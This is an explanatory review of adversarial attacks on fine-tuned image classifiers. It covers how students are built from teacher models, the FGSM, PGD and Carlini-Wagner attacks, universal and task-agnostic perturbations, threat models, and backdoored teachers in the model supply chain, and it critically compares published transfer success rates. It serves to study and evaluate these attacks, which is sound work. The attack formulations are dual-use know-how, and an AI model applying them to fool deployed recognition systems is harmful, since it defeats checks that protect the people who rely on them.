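# Why generic adversarial examples often fail against fine-tuned models, and what that means for threat models

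## What do transfer learning and adversarial examples involve?

In transfer learning, a developer takes a network that somebody else trained on a large dataset, keeps most of it, and adapts it to a new, usually narrower task. The existing network is called the teacher and the adapted one the student. An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it.

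Many teacher models are public, so anyone who wants to attack a student model can often download its teacher and develop the attack on that instead. Adversarial examples made in the usual way on the teacher often fail on the student, but attacks aimed at the layers the two models share can succeed. This difference comes from how developers build students and what each attack optimises.

### How a developer builds a student

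Most organisations, such as a company that wants to recognise its own sixty employees, lack the data and computing power to train a large network from scratch. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of InceptionV3, a 48-layer image classifier from Google that took about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight GPUs to train.

An image classifier of this kind is a stack of N layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. Shallow layers respond to lines and edges, and deeper ones to larger patterns. Everything up to the last layer is the encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The last layer is the head, which turns the feature vector into a score for each label. (Some models have a head of several layers.) Wang and colleagues describe the building of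 a student in four steps:

1. Copy the teacher's first N−1 layers, weights included.
2. Add a new head with one output for each class in the new task.
3. Freeze the first K layers, so that training cannot change their weights.
4. Train the remaining N−K layers on the new task's data.

The choice of K, the number of frozen layers, matters most for security. If K = N−1, only the head trains, and the student computes exactly the same feature vector as the teacher for any image. If K is between 0 and N−1, the shallow layers stay fixed and the deeper ones adapt. If K = 0, which is full fine-tuning, every copied weight starts at the teacher's value and can change during training. Wang and colleagues tried all three approaches on four tasks and measured the students' accuracy.

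| Student's task | Teacher | Only the head trained | Best middle cut | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | VGG-Face, 16 layers | 98.55% | 98.00% (K = 14) | 75.85% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG16, 16 layers | 88.27% | 88.22% (K = 14) | 81.72% |
| 43 types of traffic sign | VGG16, 16 layers | 62.51% | 96.16% (K = 10) | 94.39% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet50, 50 layers | 43.63% | 92.45% (K = 10) | 95.59% |

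Similarity between the tasks explains part of this. VGG-Face had already been trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 other people, so its features worked for 65 new faces without retraining. Similarity doesn't explain the iris result, because that teacher was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday things, and freezing still worked best. The amount of data probably matters there, because the iris dataset has only 16 images for each of its 1,000 people, while the traffic sign dataset has about 900 for each type of sign.

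A frozen layer needs no data, but a trainable one must learn its weights from the student's own examples, and when those are few it can fit their quirks. In a small demonstration, Wang and colleagues trained a face student on 65 people with only 10 images each. It reached 93.47% accuracy with the teacher's weights, while the same architecture with random starting weights did about as well as guessing, or roughly 1.5%. In another test, they cut the face data from 90 images a person to 50. Training only the head still gave 97.69% accuracy, but training two more layers as well gave 19.1%. Since they list a single training configuration for the face task, some of that drop may come from the optimiser's settings rather than the shortage of images. Still, freezing takes less computation and is safer with little data, and many deep-learning frameworks in 2018 trained only the head by default.

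Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is another option, which the 2018 experiments did not include. The developer keeps most of the teacher's weights fixed and trains small added parts. Adapters are small layers inserted between the existing ones. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin side is 8, the developer trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The added parts change the values passed between layers, so the student's features are no longer exactly the teacher's. Freezing the teacher's weights guarantees the same features only if the developer trains the head alone.

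### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An attacker starts from an image x with correct label y and looks for a perturbation δ, a small change to add to the image. There are two standard ways to define a good δ.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix the size of the change in advance and ask for the most damage within it:

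$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and L is the loss, which training reduces. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The limit ε is the perturbation budget.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn the problem round. They fix the wrong label t that the attacker is after and ask for the smallest change that produces it:

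$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x, x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t$$

C is the label the model assigns, D is a measure of distance, and x+δ must remain a valid image. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and is therefore easier.

Both statements require a way to measure change. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. It stays small when many pixels each change a little. The L∞ distance is the largest change at any one pixel, so an L∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. Papers use different pixel scales. A limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

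Neither distance matches human eyesight very well, which is why Wang and colleagues set their budgets in DSSIM (structural dissimilarity). It derives from SSIM, a similarity score that multiplies together comparisons of two images' brightness, contrast and local structure:

$$\text{DSSIM}=\frac{1-\text{SSIM}}{2}$$

Identical images score 0, and the budget for faces was 0.003. When they tuned an L2 budget to give a similar rate of successful attacks, the changes were easier to see and often looked like tattoos on the face. They judged this from their own viewing of the images, not from a study with other viewers.

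### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells them for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. They throw away everything except the sign and take one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

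The proposed explanation for why such a crude step works is that networks behave in a largely linear way. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and its weights have average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn. Each pixel changes by only ε, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels, and an image has a great many. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes of up to 0.25 per pixel on the 0-to-1 brightness scale led one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. People can still read these digits easily because the originals are nearly pure black and white.

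Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is a smaller step and Π is the projection, which pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. To see whether the start matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better. The conjecture concerns the model whose gradients the attacker has, and implies nothing about a different model.

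The third attack, Carlini and Wagner's, goes after the smallest change. A hard condition such as "the label must be t" gives an optimiser nothing to follow, so they replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

$$f(x')=\max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

Z gives the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. The penalty f measures how far the target's score is below the highest other score. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest constant c that still gives a successful attack, because a larger one makes the optimiser cross the boundary too quickly and change the image more than necessary. The confidence margin κ is 0 by default, so f stops falling once the target's score equals the highest other score. After that, only the distance term affects the optimisation, moving the image back towards the original. The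 result lies just over the model's decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where its answer changes.

### Filling a budget or stopping at the boundary

FGSM and PGD don't look for the smallest change that flips the label. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes FGSM as changing each pixel by ε, the maximum allowed. PGD can change some pixels by less than ε, but its objective doesn't favor smaller changes, and it keeps increasing the loss long after the label has changed.

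How far an attack pushes an image past one model's boundary affects whether it also fools a second model. Suppose an image lies 1 unit from model A's boundary and, in the same direction, 1.5 units from model B's. An attack on A that uses a budget of 4 units in that direction ends 3 units past A's boundary and 2.5 past B's, so it fools both. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just past 1 unit, so it fools A but not B. This failure doesn't show that B is robust, because the attacker stopped as soon as the image fooled A.

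Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models, each on half of the data, and counted how often adversarial examples made on one also fooled the other. The rate rose steadily as they increased κ from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Those two models had the same task and the same ten labels, which a teacher and its student generally do not, so the result does not guarantee a similar rate for fine-tuned systems. Still, it shows that when an attack that makes the smallest possible change fails, the failure is weak evidence about what the same attacker could do with the whole budget.

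FGSM can change an image more than necessary. On MNIST, when the target was the easiest wrong label, Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed an average change of 0.13, while FGSM needed 0.22 even after a search for the smallest ε that worked. On ImageNet, when any wrong label was accepted, both attacks needed 0.004.

### What the attacker can see

All three attacks use gradients, and computing gradients requires the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and black-box if they don't. Black-box attacks can be query-based or use a surrogate. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends images to the model and uses its answers either to improve a candidate image step by step or to train a replica. In a surrogate attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a different model, to which they have white-box access, and hopes that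 it works on the real one. An attacker who trains a replica from queries and then attacks the replica combines both methods.

The term "black-box" is used loosely. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) apply it both to attackers who can query the model and to those with no access to it, but they study only attackers with no access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the transfer of attacks between models separately from white-box and black-box evasion in its taxonomy, using "evasion" to mean attacks that alter a model's inputs. For a fine-tuned system, the teacher is the natural surrogate, and attackers often have white-box access to it when they lack such access to the student.

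FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are generic attacks when the attacker runs them against the teacher's own labels without considering later fine-tuning. They are generic because their objective is defined on those labels. The attacker can just as readily use the same optimisers with an objective defined on the teacher's feature vector, which makes the attack teacher-aware.

### Universal perturbations and the two meanings of "transfer"

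So far each δ belongs to one image. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that causes errors on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, require a change v that satisfies two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(C(x+v)\neq C(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over natural images, ξ is the budget, and δ here is the share of images on which v may fail. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current v doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra perturbation that moves the image across the decision boundary, adds it to v, and scales or clips v back to the budget. Computed from 10,000 images with an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the perturbations changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network.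 These percentages include all changed labels, whether or not the original label was right. Once v exists, an attacker only has to add it to an image, with no gradient or other computation.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out that "universal" refers to images, not models. The perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made on one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels on each of five others, but this demonstrates a separate property called adversarial transferability, which is the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another.

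In transfer learning, a developer moves weights from one model into another, whereas in adversarial transferability, an attacker moves an image between models that may share no weights. Zhang and colleagues study both together. They train one network, start a second from its weights and fine-tune it on new data, then compute adversarial examples on the original and test them on the fine-tuned copy. "Teacher" and "student" can refer to the original and fine-tuned models, but they are also used in distillation, which Carlini and Wagner examine as a defence. There, the student is a new network that trains on the teacher's outputs and inherits none of its weights.

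## What does each kind of attacker need to know?

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of research on adversarial machine learning, classifies attackers by what they know about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. An attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge. One who has only similar data, and perhaps the model's answers, has limited knowledge. Fine-tuned models fit this scheme badly because an attacker who has the teacher may have many of the student's weights without any access to the student.

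The table therefore separates knowledge of the teacher from knowledge of the student. In every row except the last, the attacker tailors the change to each image. The query column leaves out submitting the finished adversarial example, since every attack requires it.

| Attack | Teacher weights | Number of frozen layers | Student's labels | Student's training data | Image of the target class | Inputs to be attacked | Queries to the student |
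|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box on the student | No, but needs the student's | No | Yes, they come with the model | No | No | Yes | None |
| Query-based on the student | No | No | Visible in the answers | No | No | Yes | Hundreds to millions |
| Surrogate trained on the student's task | Helpful | No | Yes | Similar data | No | Yes | None, unless the student labels the data |
| Generic attack on the teacher, reused on the student | Yes, with a head | No | No | No | No use for one | Yes | None |
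| Feature imitation through the teacher | Yes | Yes, or a few queries | No | No | Yes | Yes | None if the frozen depth is known |
| Task-agnostic attack through the teacher | Yes | No | No | No | Only to choose the wrong label | Only for tailored changes | None, or a few tries |

### Attackers who work on the student or its task

An attacker who has the student's weights doesn't need to know where they came from and can run PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack directly on the student. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, exclude this case from their proposed defence. They argue that once a student's weights leak, the problem becomes the general one of attacking and defending a neural network.

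Full knowledge of a model doesn't guarantee a good attack, though. In a small project, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three ImageNet models on four datasets and attacked the results with FGSM and PGD. One fine-tuned model had 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten equal classes. PGD never reduced its accuracy below 23.2%, even with the largest perturbation budget, 0.5. If that budget refers to a 0-to-1 pixel scale, an attacker could turn every photograph the same flat grey. The model would then give them all the same label and be right only 10% of the time, so a better attack was possible within the budget.

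A query-based attacker doesn't need the student's weights or its teacher, and sees the labels in the student's answers. However, the attack can take many queries. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) puts the number at hundreds to millions for a successful attack. The student's owner can charge for queries, limit them or notice them. Wu and colleagues assume a limit because it is hard to build a replica of the student with few queries.

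The surrogate attacker trains their own model on the student's task, so they need the student's labels and data that resemble its training set. Zhang and colleagues did this without querying the student. Their target student sorted photographs from the STL10 dataset into ten classes, while its teacher had been trained on the 1,000 classes of a low-resolution ImageNet. They fine-tuned a second copy of the teacher on CIFAR10, which they treat as having the same ten classes as STL10, and made the adversarial examples on that copy. This took 45,000 labelled images, ten times as many as the student had trained on. Public datasets can supply that many images of common animals and vehicles, but they can hardly do so for a face recogniser trained to recognise sixty employees of one company.

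### Why a generic attack on the teacher cannot name a target

Reusing a generic attack on the teacher requires the least knowledge of the student. But it assumes that the teacher predicts labels, and many teachers don't. Self-supervised encoders learn from unlabelled images, and developers often publish them without a classification head, so they return only a feature vector. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) had to fit a linear head to such teachers before they could test an ordinary universal perturbation on them.

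Even with the teacher's head, an attacker still can't choose the student's wrong answer. An attack on the teacher can only target one of the teacher's labels, since an objective such as the Carlini-Wagner penalty needs the target's score. VGG-Face has no score for any of the 65 people its student recognises. Wang and colleagues had removed 18 celebrities from the student's dataset because the teacher already recognised them. When they tried the Carlini-Wagner attack on the teacher, they could therefore only run it untargeted.

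The untargeted goal makes sense for every label set, but what it requires depends on the model. Suppose the teacher has a single label for street signs, while the student distinguishes 43 types. An attacker who alters a photograph of a stop sign until the teacher calls it a letterbox has succeeded against the teacher. But the student has no label for letterboxes and must still pick one of its 43 signs, and "stop" may well remain the best match.

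If the two label sets overlap, the attacker can aim at a label they share. If they don't, the attacker can train a surrogate that has the student's labels, or can define the target by an example. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, choose a "threat image" x_t and state the goal as

$$F(E(x+\delta)) = F(E(x_t))$$

where E is the encoder and F is the student's head. The altered image must receive whatever label the student gives to the threat image, so the attacker can pursue the goal without knowing what that label is.

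### Knowing the teacher, the frozen layers and a target image

Wang and colleagues also define the target by an example. Their feature imitation attack alters one image until its features at a chosen layer of the teacher resemble those of the target image. They assume the attacker has white-box access to the teacher and black-box access to the student, but does not know the student's training data. The attacker may have as few as one query to the student, used to submit the adversarial image.

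But this attacker knows from the start which teacher the student came from and which layers the developer froze. Wang and colleagues consider this easy to find out, since services such as Google Cloud ML publish it in their tutorials. If the teacher is proprietary, the attacker can pose as a customer who wants to build a student. They later drop the assumption about frozen layers and let the attacker work back from the deepest layer, testing a few images on the student at each step. Knowing which layers are frozen helps the attacker choose which layer to target. On the face student, which had 15 frozen layers, targeted attacks aimed at layer 10 almost never worked.

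The attacker also needs a picture from the target class. For the untargeted version, Wang and colleagues used five pictures from different classes as guides, and the student's wrong answer could be a class outside those five. Rezaei and Liu object that an attacker trying to pass a face or fingerprint check usually has no sample of the target, and that one who did could present the sample itself. The objection seems right for an unattended login that accepts image files. It is weaker where a person also looks at the picture, because the altered image still looks like its source.

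### Attackers who don't know the student's task

Task-agnostic attacks rely on the teacher alone, and papers about them tend to stress how little else they require. For example, *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes attacks that need no knowledge of the student's dataset or labels. However, the published threat models differ in their assumptions about images.

Ban and Dong call their setting "quasi-black-box". The attacker has no access to the student's task, data or weights, and can prepare the perturbation before any student exists. The perturbation is universal, so the attacker doesn't have to see the inputs in advance. Ban and Dong computed it from ImageNet, the same images the teachers were trained on. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) don't require the teachers' training images and let the attacker use an unrelated set.

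In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) make a stronger assumption. Their attacker knows nothing about the fine-tuning but has the exact test image and tailors the perturbation to it. They expect this to produce a stronger attack than one fixed change applied to every image. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how inputs reach the system. An attacker who uploads their own photograph has the image, but one who sticks a transparent film over a camera lens must choose one change before seeing what the camera will record.

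Rezaei and Liu's attacker doesn't need an existing image to alter. The attacker starts from a blank image and changes it so that a single feature in the teacher's output becomes very large, which pushes the student towards some class with high confidence. VGG-Face has 4,096 features at that layer, so there are at most 4,096 images to try, and Rezaei and Liu report that a few tries are usually enough to get in. The attacker can't choose which person the student identifies them as.

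Lei and colleagues do claim a targeted attack on an unknown task, but "targeted" here means that the student gives an altered image the same label as a chosen threat image. In one experiment, the threat image was a photograph of a sheep and the student classified CIFAR10, which has no class for sheep. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, but an attacker who didn't know the student couldn't have predicted which label it would give the sheep. To pick a particular label, the attacker needs an image that the student assigns to it, much like the target photograph in Wang and colleagues' attack.

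Their results also show that an attack on an unknown task works better when the attacker has images similar to the student's. They trained the program that generates the perturbations on the attacker's own collection, then attacked students that classified ten kinds of animal. On average over ten encoders, the attack succeeded in 60.8% of cases when the attacker's collection was CIFAR10, and in 97.7% when the images came from the same animal dataset that the students used. Attackers who can guess the general subject of a student's task therefore have an advantage, even if the threat model treats the task as unknown.

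Similarly, an attacker may not need to know how many layers the developer froze, but the attack's success may still depend on that number. Rezaei and Liu kept the encoder fixed when they trained their face students, as did Lei and colleagues in most of their experiments. Zheng and colleagues tested students whose developers had changed the encoder through full or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. An attacker can run any of these attacks without knowing the number of frozen layers, but success against a fixed encoder is poor evidence about a student whose encoder has changed.

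### What the attacker exchanges

Attacks through the teacher require less access to the student, but not necessarily less knowledge overall. The face student's developer froze everything except the head, which connects 4,096 features to 65 people and has about 266,000 weights. The whole network, a standard 16-layer VGG, has about 134 million. An attacker who knows the teacher and the frozen depth therefore already has about 99.8% of the student's weights, even though the student is classed as black-box in the threat model. The attacker lacks the 0.2% that link features to each person, and uses a photograph of the target instead.

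Knowing which teacher model the developer downloaded is less useful to an attacker if the developer then fully fine-tuned it.

Attacking through the teacher is attractive because it takes less work than querying the student. Queries have to be repeated for each student and often for each image, while the teacher's identity may be printed in a tutorial. If it isn't, a few well-chosen queries can sometimes reveal it. Work on one teacher can also be reused against many students. Rezaei and Liu suggest that an attacker could build a database of crafted inputs for each popular teacher and use it on every system built from that model. These attackers don't need the student's weights or training data, so a developer who keeps those secret but names the teacher in public documentation is still exposed.

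### Reading a teacher and tampering with it

All the attacks in the table leave the teacher as its publisher made it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the teacher's weights before the developer downloads them, so that students built on it behave normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an attacker who alters only the teacher from one who can also see and manipulate the student's training. Both need write access to something in the developer's supply chain, which is possible partly because the platforms that host models often don't vet them properly. A developer can catch a swapped file by comparing its checksum with the one the original publisher gives, but this doesn't stop an attacker who only reads the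 weights, because that attacker uses the genuine teacher. Zhang and colleagues warn of a case in between, where somebody publishes a teacher in order to attack the students that others build from it. Such a publisher may not need a backdoor, since they already have the weights.

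## How often do adversarial examples made for the teacher fool the student?

An attacker would probably start by reusing a generic attack on the teacher, because this requires little knowledge of the student. Published success rates range from under 0.3% to over 80%. Averaging them would mean little, because the studies used different attacks, allowed different amounts of change to the input and counted success differently.

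### Near-total failure in 2018

Wang and colleagues tested whether existing attacks on the teacher would fool the student without specifically targeting the teacher's features. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the teachers of their face, iris, traffic sign and flower students, then gave the altered images to the students. On each task, fewer than 0.3% of the images fooled the student. If they used 1,000 images that the student had classified correctly, as in their other untargeted tests, at most two worked on any task.

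The attack failed even against the face and iris students, which computed exactly the same feature vectors as their teachers. Wang and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks on a teacher do not transfer to its students, and attribute this to the student's new head.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the attack's confidence margin κ, the distance measure or the number of images. Wang and colleagues built on open-source versions of existing attacks. If they kept the default of κ = 0, the attack altered each image only just enough to change the teacher's answer.

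The iris student provides indirect evidence that the changes in the Carlini-Wagner images were very small. This student was so sensitive to noise that the paper's feature attack made it misclassify nearly every image, even when the attack targeted the wrong layer. Yet only 0.3% of the Carlini-Wagner images fooled it. If the changes in those images had been as large as the feature attack's, noise alone should have fooled this student far more often.

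So the experiment compares an attack that uses its whole budget with one that probably stopped as early as it could. A fairer test would run PGD on the teacher's labels with the same DSSIM budget, or raise κ, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing either.

### Over 80% success against a fine-tuned digit classifier

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their clearest example is a student that classifies handwritten digits from the USPS dataset and whose teacher was trained on MNIST. Both models have the same ten labels.

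The experiment used pairs of five-layer networks. The first network in each pair was trained on 60,000 MNIST digits and the second on 74 USPS digits. The second network was then tested for accuracy on USPS test images that had been altered using FGSM on the first network. The source of the second network's starting weights varied between pairs.

| Starting weights of the second network | Accuracy on the altered images |
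|---|---|
| The first network, after its MNIST training | 17.53% |
| A third network, from which the first had also started | 70.59% |
| Random | Over 80% |

The attack used only images that the second network had classified correctly, so 17.53% accuracy means the attack fooled the fine-tuned student 82.47% of the time. The labels and the attack are the same in every row, so inherited weights probably account for much of the difference. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second networks also differed in how much they had learned about digits before they saw the 74 examples.

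The budget was 0.125 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 16 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, and FGSM uses all of it. The student's tiny training set may also have helped the attacker, because fine-tuning on about seven examples of each digit may have left the student very close to its teacher. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training images for another student from 50 to 500, but they report the effect only for white-box attacks, so their results don't show whether the 82% would hold for a student trained on thousands of images.

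Raw accuracy can mislead when the students aren't equally robust to begin with. On one task, where the teacher had learned from photographs of house numbers and the student read MNIST, fine-tuning raised accuracy under white-box FGSM from 50.86% to 84.96%. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each student's results under the two kinds of attack:

$$\gamma=\frac{a_b-a_w}{a_w}$$

Here a_b is the student's accuracy on adversarial images made with the teacher, and a_w is its accuracy on those made with the student's own gradients. If γ is 0, the two attacks reduce the student's accuracy equally. γ is usually positive, which means the attack through the teacher is weaker.

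For the fine-tuned USPS student, γ fell below 0 at the 0.125 budget, meaning that images made on the teacher lowered the student's accuracy more than images made on the student itself. This reflects a limit of FGSM, which takes a single step and can miss better changes within the same budget. Full access is still not a disadvantage, since an attacker who has it could also use the teacher's images. γ also depends heavily on its denominator, the accuracy under the white-box attack. If accuracy is 5% under that attack and 10% with the teacher's images, γ is 1, but if the figures are 50% and 55%, γ is only 0.1.

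Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the attack is easier when the teacher was trained on data similar to the student's. They built two MNIST students with 600 training images each. One student's teacher was trained on 5,000 USPS digits, which are also handwritten, and the other's on 5,000 coloured house numbers. The student with the USPS teacher was more accurate and more robust to white-box attacks, but it was more vulnerable to adversarial images made on its teacher. A developer who picks the closest available teacher for accuracy may therefore also make this attack easier.

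Most of Zhang and colleagues' other results agree. When they repeated the experiment with a 28-layer network, the fine-tuned student was again easier to fool through its teacher than a network trained from scratch. The exception was a pair of networks that both started from an MNIST model and then learned coloured digits. By their measure, attacks transferred less easily between these two than between networks with no common origin. They suggest that handwritten digits were too unlike the later tasks for the common start to matter.

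### Universal perturbations on self-supervised teachers

Ban and Dong found substantial error rates without shared labels, so not every generic attack needs them. They fitted a linear ImageNet head to each of three self-supervised teachers, computed universal perturbations on these models, and tested the perturbations on students for ten other datasets. They used two generic attacks, the original universal perturbation (UAP) and UAPEPGD, which adds momentum so that each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

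| Teacher | Students' average error under UAP | Students' average error under UAPEPGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 43.86% | 59.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.16% | 69.28% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 55.16% | 66.95% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Among the ResNet-101 students, error under UAPEPGD ranged from 13.88% to 94.12% depending on the dataset. The figures also slightly favour the attacker because Ban and Dong evaluated each perturbation at four points during its computation and reported the best result.

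The attacks were weaker against the students than against the teacher. With the ResNet-101 teacher, UAP produced an error rate of 88.14% on ImageNet, and UAPEPGD produced 94.62%. UAP's average error rate on the students was 43.86%, about half its ImageNet figure but still far above 0.3%.

### How researchers count success

Ban and Dong define the attacker's goal as changing the student's label, but the success rate in their tables is the error rate on all perturbed test images. This includes images that the student would have misclassified even without the perturbation, so their figures need some correction before they are compared with the others.

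Suppose a student classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. An attacker perturbs all 100, and 40 of the 80 become wrong. Of the 20 that were already wrong, two become right, six change to another wrong label and 12 keep the same wrong label. There are at least three defensible ways to report this:

| What the researcher counts | Success rate | Rate with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified images that become wrong | 40 of 80, or 50% | 0% |
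| All errors on perturbed images | 58 of 100, or 58% | 20% |
| All labels that change | 48 of 100, or 48% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy figures, which convert directly to the count in the first row. Ban and Dong use the count in the second row, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the one in the third when they introduced universal perturbations.

If e is the student's error on clean images and E its error on perturbed ones, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns wrong is at least

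$$\frac{E-e}{1-e}$$

The true share is higher if the perturbation corrects some of the student's mistakes. For E = 43.86%, the formula gives about 38% if the student's clean error is 10%, but 20% if its clean error is 30%. Ban and Dong's results tables don't list clean errors, so we can't make this correction for all ten tasks. It would be small for at least one task, since Ban and Dong mention a student that reached about 97% accuracy on clean STL10 photographs.

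Clean error can be much larger than that. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) lists the clean accuracy of students built on eleven encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10. On average, the students classified 93.34% of CIFAR10 images correctly, but only 66.41% of the house-number images in SVHN. If all errors counted as successes, an attack on the SVHN students would have an average "success rate" of 33.59% even if it left every image unchanged.

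Some models, such as the iris student, fail under almost any disturbance. Ban and Dong's results tables have no row for random noise, so it is also hard to tell how much of the error comes from the direction of the perturbation and how much comes from its size.

Targeted attacks need a different measure of success. Lei and colleagues report the share of altered images that receive the target label, including images that already belonged to the target class. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR10 test set, so the student still has about 10% accuracy when the targeted rate is 100%.

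### Which differences matter most

A smaller experiment on phone apps helps isolate the effect of the choice of attack. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, built students like those in Android apps and attacked them in several ways, including a generic attack on the public teacher. Their main student was a flower classifier built on MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, with only the head trained. FGSM images made on the teacher fooled the student 16% of the time, and Carlini-Wagner images 4%.

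| Study | Attack on the teacher | Budget | Labels of teacher and student | Model | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Carlini-Wagner | Not given | Different | VGG-Face, VGG16, ResNet50 | Student misclassifies the altered image | Under 0.3% |
| Huang and Chen | Carlini-Wagner | 0.2 | Different | MobileNetV2 | Correct image becomes wrong | 4% |
| Huang and Chen | FGSM | 0.025 | Different | MobileNetV2 | Correct image becomes wrong | 16% |
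| Ban and Dong | UAP | L∞ of 0.05, about 13 of 255 levels | Different | ResNet-101 | Any error on a perturbed image | 43.86% |
| Ban and Dong | UAPEPGD | L∞ of 0.05, about 13 of 255 levels | Different | ResNet-101 | Any error on a perturbed image | 59.34% |
| Zhang and colleagues | FGSM | L∞ of about 16 of 255 levels | Same | Five-layer network | Correct image becomes wrong | 82.47% |

The choice of attack seems to matter a great deal. Huang and Chen also tried the same attacks on a surrogate that they had fine-tuned from the same teacher to separate the attacked class from another of the student's classes. FGSM images from this surrogate fooled the student 34% of the time, but Carlini-Wagner images did so only 12% of the time. So the Carlini-Wagner attack was weaker even when the attacker had a model much closer to the student. Huang and Chen noticed that the Carlini-Wagner images looked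 almost identical to the originals, while the FGSM images contained faint changes.

These percentages come from only 50 images of a single flower, bougainvillea, so 4% is two images and 16% is eight. Four of their experiments used the same teacher, dataset and noise-based attack, and the attack through the teacher fooled the student with seven images in three of them and eleven in the other. A difference of a few images could easily be chance. The contrast between the two attacks is more convincing because it appears with both the teacher and the surrogate.

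The success rate also depends on the student's task. The noise-based attack on the same teacher fooled a CIFAR10 student on 6% of aeroplane pictures and a traffic sign student on 34% of stop signs. The paper attributes the traffic sign result to how similar the signs are to one another. Since it tested one class per dataset, the result may also reflect something particular about stop signs.

The effect of shared labels is harder to isolate. Zhang and colleagues got the highest rate with a teacher and student that shared labels, but they also used the largest stated L∞ budget, low-resolution digits and a student trained on 74 images. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) tested a defence in which a secret key alters every image before the student classifies it. Adversarial examples made on the teacher were not effective against students adapted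 by full fine-tuning or LoRA, even though they classified the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as the teacher. The key may well have stopped the attack, so the result can't show that ordinary fine-tuning would stop it.

Together, the experiments suggest that Wang and colleagues' result depends heavily on their attack. Different labels alone can't explain it, since Ban and Dong's students also had different labels from their teachers. Nor can a changed encoder, because the face and iris students kept theirs. A very small perturbation is consistent with both the iris result and the weak Carlini-Wagner results on phone models. None of these studies ran the decisive comparison, which would vary only κ or the budget while keeping the teacher, student and images fixed.

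### Do generic attacks still transfer poorly?

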